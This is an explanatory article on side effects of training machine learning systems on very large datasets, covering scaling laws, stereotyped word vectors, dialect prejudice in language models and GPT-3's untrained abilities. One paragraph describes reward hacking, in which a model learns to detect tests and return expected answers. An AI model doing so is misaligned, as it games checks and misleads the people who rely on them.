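# Unintended consequences of training machine learning systems on very large datasets

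## What training on very large datasets involves

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The program picks up whatever patterns the examples contain, whether or not anyone had them in mind. A designer can look through a few thousand examples, but modern systems learn from collections of text and images too large for any group of people to look through. As a side effect of this training, they have repeatedly done things that their designers neither asked for nor expected, such as repeating old prejudices or reciting strangers' contact details.

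Many of the best-documented side effects come from language models. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text and can then write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

### How a language model learns

A language model handles text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The ratio depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens for 16.2 billion words of web pages, or about 0.7 words per token. Some newer tokenizers can fit several words into one token. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses one of these, and its 12.5 trillion tokens of training text would be more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers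 it was compared against. Token counts for different models are therefore only roughly comparable.

The model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Small current models have about a billion parameters, and the largest have more than a trillion. Given a stretch of text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this process trillions of times. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token in it. This is a major reason the datasets could grow so large.

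The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average, over all the tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the sum. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6.

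Developers train models in stages. One of the fullest recent accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models and their training data. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The largest model learned most of its knowledge in this stage, by predicting the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and worked reasoning, a step now called mid-training.

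Post-training uses examples and rewards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. The K2-Horizon team trained a separate version of the model in each of five fields, including search and scientific reasoning, by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that scored well. The team then merged the five versions into one model and trained it on demonstrations to imitate. This last round used roughly 330 billion tokens, about a fiftieth as many as pretraining.

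### How large the collections have become

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of machine learning models, finds that the datasets used to train language models have grown 3.7-fold a year. The older figures in the table come from Epoch. Most of the newer ones come from the developers: Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the page that accompanies Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*. The figure for Llama 4 Scout appears in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on how much they disclose.

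| Model | Developer, year | Training data in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | about 11 billion | Epoch AI |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | about 370 billion | Epoch AI |
| Llama 2 | Meta, 2023 | about 2 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3 | Meta, 2024 | about 15 trillion | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, 2025 | 15.5 trillion | *Kimi K2* |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | about 36 trillion | Epoch AI |
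| Llama 4 Scout | Meta, 2025 | about 40 trillion, images included | Stanford CRFM |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi, 2026 | about 48 trillion, images, video and audio included | Xiaomi |

Training datasets grew more than three-thousandfold from GPT-2 to Qwen3, in a little over six years, though the figures in the table call for some caution. Epoch counts "datapoints", which are not always tokens, so the first two rows indicate only the order of magnitude. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 gave only "more than 30 trillion tokens" for the overall mixture. The 40 trillion for Scout comes from Meta's model card, which Stanford CRFM cites and which lists about 22 trillion for Maverick, another model in the family. Epoch also lists a far higher figure, 150 trillion, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it lists 23 trillion for the smaller model that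 OpenAI released on the same day. The gap is odd enough that the higher figure is best left out.

Some of this text is synthetic, meaning that other models produced it. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage of more than 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, then about 5 trillion more in which Alibaba raised the share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data.

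Fifteen trillion tokens, slightly less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2, are about 11.25 trillion English words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 85,000 years to read them all. That is also about 32,000 times the 350 million words that an average person of college age has met, according to an estimate cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

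### Where the text comes from

Training data usually starts as a web crawl, a copy of a large part of the public web made by an automated program. The best-known public crawl, Common Crawl, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, according to Epoch. Much of that text is junk, so the main task is filtering it out.

Early collections relied on human judgement to select pages. For the one that Kaplan and colleagues used, OpenAI took only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had shared in links that earned at least three points from other users. That left 20.3 million documents. This was weak editorial control, though someone had presumably looked at each page.

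Developers rely on programs for nearly every decision about what a very large dataset contains. DeepSeek filters out web pages that software has generated in bulk or from templates. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, describes rules that detect email addresses and phone numbers in the material its developers collected themselves. A program replaces each one with a neutral placeholder so that the surrounding text stays usable. To remove duplicates, a program can convert every page to a standard form, compute a short code from the result and discard pages whose codes match. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used this method on text from FineWeb, a filtered web collection, to make sure that none of its test pages also appeared among its training pages.

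Developers then choose how much of each kind of data to include. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the mix for Llama 3 as roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English. The K2-Horizon team chose its mix by predicting how a full-scale model trained on each candidate mix would score on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. This is a sensible way to get a capable model, but it means that patterns no benchmark measures have no influence on the choice.

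Builders look at only samples of their data. A hundred people reading training text for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cover about 3 billion words in a year, or one word in every 3,750 of a 15-trillion-token collection. A sample of that size is good for estimating how common something is, but poor for finding something that occurs in a few hundred documents out of billions, unless the reader already knows what to search for.

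Many discoveries about what training datasets contain have been made late and by outsiders. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), on a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, observes that people who audit published collections keep finding things the builders did not report. For example, an audit of the image collection LAION-5B found illegal pictures after its release. The Wieszcz team audited its own collection before training, but that collection has 3.1 billion words, which one person reading nonstop could finish in 24 years. The same kind of audit would be hard to repeat on collections thousands of times larger. Outside auditors also need access to the data. The K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of training data for anyone to inspect, whereas Stanford CRFM gave Meta a score of zero for disclosing which public datasets were its five largest sources.

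### The scaling law for data

Why would developers want so much text that they cannot read it? A good part of the answer is a formula. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained many models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and plotted the loss. When the model was large enough that only the data held it back, the points followed a simple curve:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

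*D* is the number of tokens, and the fit gave α ≈ 0.095 and *D*<sub>c</sub> ≈ 54 trillion tokens. The constant *D*<sub>c</sub> depends on the tokenizer and has no deeper meaning. The exponent α matters more because it determines how much the loss falls as the data grows. Multiplying the data by a given factor cuts the loss by the same proportion at any starting size. Doubling the data cuts it by about 6 per cent, and ten times the data cuts it by about 20 per cent. Across the whole range of the experiments, the loss given by the formula falls from about 4.0 to about 2.1, so the typical probability given to the correct token rises from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent.

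Doubling the text lowers the loss by only six per cent, and halving the loss would take some 1,500 times as much text. The law was still attractive because it was regular. The researchers saw no sign of the curve flattening at the upper end of their range, and lower loss tends to go with better results on many tasks at once. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that such laws "de-risk" investment because a company can work out beforehand what a given improvement in loss will cost, which is possible in few research projects. Web text was also cheap, since it needed no labelling.

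The 2020 paper advised anyone with a bigger computing budget to build a much bigger model and add only modestly more text, about five times as much for a model eight times the size. GPT-3 fits that advice, with 175 billion parameters and only about two tokens of text per parameter. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law and got a ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter, which *Wieszcz-XIX* still uses as its yardstick. Developers learned that they were short of data more from this revision than from the original law. They have since gone far beyond the revised ratio. The K2-Horizon model with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 per parameter, which makes sense when a small model is cheaper to run for the rest of its working life.

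Taken literally, the law's formula lets the loss fall towards zero. This cannot happen, because no reader could predict every next word of a text, so later versions add a minimum loss that more data cannot reduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives that version and treats it as an empirical model that holds within the measured range, not as a universal theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually fit these curves while keeping the kind of training data and the model's design fixed.

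The return on more data also appears to depend on the kind of data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent from two measurable properties of a text: how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model is given more of the preceding text (γ), and how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with the distance between them (β). The predicted exponent is γ/(2β), which is about 0.185 in one of the paper's tests. This figure is not strictly comparable with 0.095, because the newer theory uses loss above a floor.

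### What the loss leaves out

These formulas all describe the loss, which is an average over billions of predictions. It can fall smoothly while a model's individual abilities change abruptly or go unnoticed. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where the seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a particular day. Their best-known example is GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic. A developer can use the scaling law to estimate how much better a model will predict text, but not what the model will learn in order to do so.

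The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token in the text, so it does not distinguish wanted patterns from unwanted ones. If sentences about engineers in a dataset continue with "he" 70 per cent of the time and "she" 30 per cent, a model that gives each pronoun an even chance has an average loss of 0.69 on that word. A model that reproduces the 70–30 split has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the parameters towards the split, by the same arithmetic that moves them towards "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Learning a grammatical rule lowers the loss, and so does learning a slur that is common in a certain kind of forum or a phone number that appears on many pages.

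Ganguli and colleagues generated text from language models of increasing size and scored it for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size, even though larger models have lower loss. This shows that a model can improve on its training objective while becoming worse from a user's point of view. The experiment varied the number of parameters, not the amount of data, so it does not show that training on more text makes a model more toxic.

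Side effects of this kind differ from failures caused by a badly chosen goal. For example, a developer might reward a model during post-training for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and the model might learn to write programs that detect the tests and return the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the K2-Horizon team audited its models for it. Cleaner pretraining text would not remove the incentive, because the trick earns the reward regardless of what text the model was pretrained on. The pronoun skew, however, would disappear if the text were evenly split between the pronouns, even with the same training goal.

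Distinguishing faults in the data from faults in the goal matters in practice because they need different repairs. A developer who has traced a fault to the data can filter or rebalance the collection, while a fault in the goal calls for a different way of scoring the model. Next-word prediction is arguably a badly chosen goal itself, since nobody wants a perfect imitation of the web, so it is partly reasonable to treat every side effect of the data as a failure of the goal. User ratings are harder to classify because they are both data and goal once a developer turns them into a reward, and a fault in them can call for either repair.

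## Word vectors that learned social prejudice

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues at Google published word2vec, a method for computing word vectors from very large amounts of text, and tried it on about six billion tokens of Google News. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), they hoped that the vectors would improve machine translation, search and question answering. Three years later, outside researchers reported that the public vectors reproduced common stereotypes about women.

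### How a word becomes a list of numbers

Word2vec learns about a word from the company it keeps. In one version, the program takes a word and predicts which words stand within a few places of it on either side. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give the probability that a word *c* appears near a word *w* as

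$$p(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{i}\exp(u_i \cdot v_w)}$$

Here *v*<sub>w</sub> is the vector for *w*, and *u*<sub>c</sub> is a second vector that the program keeps for each word as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to make the neighbours that occurred more probable. In practice the program uses faster approximations of this formula. "Doctor" and "physician" tend to appear near "patient" and "hospital", so their vectors have to give similar predictions and end up pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

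The differences between vectors turned out to carry meaning as well. If a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the word closest to the result, leaving aside the three it started from, is "queen". The formula gives a rough explanation. Taking logarithms, the combined vector scores each neighbour *c* as

$$u_c \cdot (v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}}) = \log \frac{p(c \mid \text{king})\; p(c \mid \text{woman})}{p(c \mid \text{man})} + \text{constant}$$

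Suppose that "throne" is 50 times as probable near "king" as near "man". The combined vector then represents a word that appears near the same words as "woman", except that "throne" is 50 times as probable near it. "Queen" nearly fits that description.

Google's team tested its vectors on 19,544 analogy questions on topics such as capital cities, currencies and plurals. One group of questions used pairs like "brother" and "sister", so vectors that recorded gender clearly would score well on those. None of the question types dealt with stereotypes. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called such biases "easy to overlook when designers are creating systems".

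### Gender analogies and the trouble with them

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined Google's public vectors for three million words and phrases. The arithmetic that produces "queen" also produced the analogy in their title. To avoid hand-picked examples, they used a program to list pairs of words whose difference pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half the workers considered 29 of the pairs stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and at least half considered 72 appropriate, such as queen–king.

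The gender bias was not limited to one collection of text or one algorithm. The team ranked occupations from "she" to "he" in the Google News vectors and in vectors that another program, GloVe, had computed from a web crawl. The two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.81. The team had originally thought that news text might contain little gender bias, since professional journalists write much of it.

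The famous analogies are weaker evidence of prejudice than they look. In the standard software, the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can never be "doctor", because the search skips the words in the question. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) removed that restriction. The answer became "doctor", and the same query for "computer programmer" returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker". However, accuracy on Google's analogy questions also fell, from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because the program now returned a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". If the restriction is a reason to dismiss "homemaker", it is also a reason to dismiss "queen".

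The restriction does not fully explain the results. With "doctor" ruled out, the software could still have returned many other words, and for "he" and "she" it returned "nurse". For "man" and "woman" it returned "gynecologist", which is not derogatory. The vectors do contain information about gender, but a single analogy is a poor measure of how much of that information is prejudice.

Researchers also choose which queries to run and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini and others accidentally ran their queries backwards in the first version of a paper and still reported biased results. In a later version, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average in the list of answers.

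### The word association test

A better measure came from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and they are faster when the pairing matches an association they already have. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a version for word vectors, with the cosine in place of the reaction time. It needs two lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*. The lean of a single word *w* towards *A* is

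$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size for the two target lists is

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the target words}}$$

Here is an invented example in which *X* is "engineer" and "mechanic", *Y* is "librarian" and "nurse", *A* is just "he" and *B* is just "she".

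| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Lean *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| mechanic | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| librarian | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The average lean is +0.15 for *X* and −0.15 for *Y*, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four leans is about 0.17, so *d* is about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. To see whether chance could explain the result, the test regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words split into two pairs in only six ways, so chance alone would produce a difference this large one time in six. Lists of eight words each allow 12,870 groupings, which is enough for a convincing result.

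Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychology experiments, which kept them from choosing words to suit the conclusion. They ran the test on GloVe vectors from a web crawl of 840 billion tokens and repeated it on Google's news vectors, which came from about 100 billion. Caliskan and colleagues report these effect sizes, among others:

| Target words | Attribute words | Web crawl | Google News |
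|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | career / family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | male / female | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | male / female | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

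The same calculation produced the racial association, the harmless one between flowers and pleasantness, and plain facts. The gender lean of 50 occupation words in the web vectors correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015. In an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) wrote that "bias is the regularities discovered". They argued that people can tell a prejudice from other regularities only by the harm it does, and that the text gives a program no measure of harm.

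These associations also appeared in Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When Caliskan and colleagues entered two Turkish sentences, the English translation was "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

The results are good evidence for the direction of an association but much poorer evidence for its strength. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, *d* mostly measures how cleanly the two lists separate rather than how far apart they are. If every lean in the invented example were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.8. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that young and old people's names both lie closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, so the figure of 1.21 for age reflects only a difference in degree. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that Ethayarajh and colleagues have proved that the test systematically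 overestimates bias.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a repair. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found the single direction, *g*, that accounted for most of the difference within the pairs. From every word that ought to be neutral they then removed the part that lay along *g*, and rescaled what was left to length 1:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

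A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to every neutral word. "Nurse" was now equally close to "he" and "she", and the vectors still did well on standard tasks.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the correction had removed the gender information. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original vectors and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original lean 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Zhao and colleagues had tried to prevent the bias during training instead,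 and with their vectors the classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

The correction had changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but had left most distances between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could still learn to favour words typical of men's résumés, even if it never used a gendered word. Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about this kind of indirect bias and had estimated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

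The words with the strongest lean include "breastfeeding" and "training camp", which would probably fall into different groups by topic alone, so the 92.5 per cent may overstate how much prejudice remained. Gonen and Goldberg's check on occupations is less open to this objection. They counted how many male-leaning words were close to each occupation and compared the count with the occupation's original lean. The correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after the correction.

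### Dialect prejudice in language models

Developers of language models have met a similar difficulty in post-training. They can train a model not to say hostile things about Black people, but hostile associations may remain where nobody mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for these associations using African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They gave language models texts with the same meaning in this dialect and in standard American English, such as "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room", and asked for judgements about the speaker. Because the meaning is the same, if a model judges the two speakers differently, the dialect must be the reason.

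The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, to convict them of crimes and to sentence them to death. The stereotypes behind these answers were more negative than any recorded in experiments on people, and most closely resembled those from before the civil rights movement. This comparison is uncertain because people in experiments may hide what they think. The decisions were also hypothetical. The study shows which associations the models had, but a real recruitment system would involve other information and safeguards.

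Training on human feedback, the usual way to make a chatbot polite, did not remove the covert prejudice and could even widen the gap between what a model said openly about Black people and how it judged speakers of the dialect. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which gave uniformly positive descriptions when the text named a person's race. A likely reason is that human raters mark down an openly racist sentence but see nothing wrong with a single answer that suggests a modest job for someone. The correction for word vectors had similarly reduced the bias its designers measured but left related associations in place.

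More recent tests still find social prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models linked text in African American English with more negative housing-related adjectives than text with the same meaning in standard English. They did the same with Nigerian Pidgin, but with different stereotypes. The models did not penalize Standard Nigerian English as consistently, so the paper argues that a dialect's prestige matters separately from the speaker's nationality and race.

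Other studies have tested how models write the dialect rather than how they judge its speakers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how six models continued real posts in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", and over the whole test all six leaned towards standard English. Adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran shifted this preference more than changing the prompt or further training did. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models from 2024 could produce a version of the dialect, but did not use its grammar as native speakers do. Because these tests measure different things from the questions about jobs and trials, they show that dialect bias has persisted, but not whether it has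 become stronger or weaker.

### What the quantity of text contributed

Word vectors need a great deal of text to learn anything subtle, whether a fact or a prejudice. When Mikolov and colleagues increased the training text from 24 million words to 783 million, the accuracy of vectors with 300 numbers rose from 23 to 46 per cent on a set of analogy questions. Simply counting how often words appear together would not have found the stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers mention what is unusual. To place "nurse" nearer to "female", a program has to compare all the other words that each appears with, which takes a lot of text.

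More text reduces random error, but not a bias that most of the text shares. Suppose again that 70 per cent of sentences about engineers continue with "he". In a sample of ten such sentences, the share will typically differ from 70 per cent by about 14 percentage points. In a sample of a million, it will differ by about 0.05 points, so more text brings the share closer to 70 per cent, not to 50. Adding text reduces a prejudice only if the new text leans the other way, which depends on who wrote it.

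The effect sizes that Caliskan and colleagues report for web and news vectors fit this account. The web crawl was about eight times as large as the news collection. The gender results hardly differ between the two, but the results that depend on less common names differ a great deal. The effect for African American names is 0.58 in the news vectors and 1.41 in the web vectors, and the effect for old people's names appears only in the web vectors. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the weaker news results to noise, because many of the names are rare in that collection. The type of text and the algorithm also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity. Web pages may be more hostile to Black people than news articles are, but that would not easily explain why the effect for old people's names, such as Ethel and Mortimer, changed too, so the quantity of text probably played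 a part.

For dialect, the problem may be partly a shortage of text written in it. A model that imitated its data perfectly would continue a post in African American English in the same dialect, as its writer did. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, and reports that filters remove it disproportionately often. In a collection of 15 trillion tokens, those shares would be roughly 1 to 27 billion tokens, if the documents were of average length. That is a lot of text, but enlarging the whole collection doesn't increase the dialect's share, and stricter filtering can reduce it. Post-training may add to the problem, because the reward models used to score a model's answers often rate text in the dialect lower. Developers would have to correct the filters and the scoring as well as collect more writing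 by people who use the dialect.

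## GPT-3 and abilities nobody trained for

GPT-3 is a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI presented in May 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, mostly in English text from the web and books. The model could translate, add three-digit numbers and pick up an invented task from a few examples, without separate training for any of these.

OpenAI had expected GPT-3 to gain some abilities it was not specifically trained for. At the time, researchers usually took a pretrained model and trained it again on thousands of labelled examples of each new task. GPT-2 had shown that a model could sometimes manage without this second training, but it scored only 4 per cent on one test of factual questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a much larger model would do much better (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). They hoped for a model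 that could adapt to new tasks, but they did not choose which skills it would acquire from its training text.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. To get a translation from GPT-3, the user can write several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one English sentence alone. The most probable continuation is a French version of that sentence. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning. A GPT-3 prompt can hold 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. The model's parameters stay the same, so nothing carries over from one prompt to the next.

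The best evidence that GPT-3 had abilities nobody trained for comes from tasks that Brown and colleagues made up. In one, GPT-3 had to restore a word after a program had put random punctuation marks or spaces between its letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8 per cent of the time with only an instruction, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with many. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear in the training text, though the team could not rule it out. GPT-3 could also use a new word after a single definition. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". But it almost never restored a word spelled backwards, even with many examples. The team left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch when given the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

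GPT-2 had already learned some translation by accident. OpenAI had filtered its training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and the model could translate a little between the two languages. For GPT-3, OpenAI let other languages in, and they made up 7 per cent of the words. Translations are usually scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a person's translation on a scale from 0 to 100. From French to English, GPT-3 scored 21 with an instruction alone, 34 with one example and 39 with 64 examples. From English to French it reached only 33, compared with 46 for the best system trained on translations.

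The team tested GPT-3's arithmetic with ten sets of 2,000 problems. Given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and about a tenth of the five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, the team searched its training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. The search covered only sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus", so it would have missed sums set out in a table. Still, many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was calculating rather than recalling answers.

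GPT-3 could also write short computer programs. Ganguli and colleagues cite measurements of this ability from a family of Google models, in which the share of programs that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent as the number of parameters increased from 68 to 138 billion. Programming began as a side effect, but developers now deliberately include large amounts of code in the training text.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

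Ganguli and colleagues argued from results like these that although the average loss is predictable, a developer cannot foresee which abilities a model will have, what people will ask of it, or what it will write in reply. An ability can jump while the loss falls smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of all the text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 0.001 to 1. The loss on that token falls by 6.9, but the average loss, which is about 2, falls by only 0.000007, too little for anyone to notice.

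Three-digit addition is the clearest example of an ability GPT-3 gained without being trained for it. Every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30 per cent, while the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60 per cent.

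Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and list 300 billion training tokens for each. The 370 billion in the table of dataset sizes is an outside count. The jump in the models' ability to add therefore shows the effect of model size and the extra computation a larger model uses on each token, not the effect of more data. The series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, so it cannot show how abrupt the change was.

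The amount of text may still matter, because the experiment never varied it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) do not plot abilities against data in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, because many families of models use the same number of training examples at every size. But one of their comparisons suggests that more text can make up for fewer parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about as much computation, which implies roughly four times as much text, and both models scored well above chance on MMLU.

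### Uses that nobody had planned

A developer also has to foresee what people will ask of a model. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could steer the game to any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

Ganguli and colleagues then tested their own language models on predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, a use they thought nobody should adopt. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, who also had risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the chance of a new offence within two years. The team described each defendant to the models in the same words that earlier researchers had used with human volunteers, and included a few solved cases. They measured accuracy and the false positive rate, which is the share of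 people who did not reoffend that the model had wrongly predicted would. For an even-handed predictor, the rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants would be 1.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

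A general language model had come close to a specialized tool at a task nobody had built it for, and it had a similar racial skew. The last ratio is a little uncertain, because the rates given for it, 30 per cent for Black defendants and 12.6 per cent for white ones, would make it 2.4. Both rates are lower than COMPAS's 45 and 24 per cent, so the model wrongly flagged fewer people in each group. Since its accuracy was no better, it must have missed more of those who did reoffend. The source of the skew is also unclear, because the solved cases in the prompt came from the same biased records. Ganguli and colleagues think the skew came partly from those cases and partly from pretraining.

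Accuracy in this experiment rose gradually with model size, so the ability is a better example of one that goes unnoticed than of one that appears suddenly. Even a developer who could forecast every benchmark score perfectly would have missed it, because no benchmark for language models tested for it.

### Translations hidden in the training text

The ability to translate has a partly mundane explanation. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched for translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters whose developers had not deliberately included any. A first program labelled the language of each of the 780 billion tokens and picked out passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. A second program turned each sentence in those passages into a vector, much like a word vector, and matched English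 sentences with sentences in the other language whose vectors were close.

The search found more than 30 million pairs of sentences that were translations of each other, in only 0.34 per cent of the passages. To check their quality, the team trained an ordinary translation system from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

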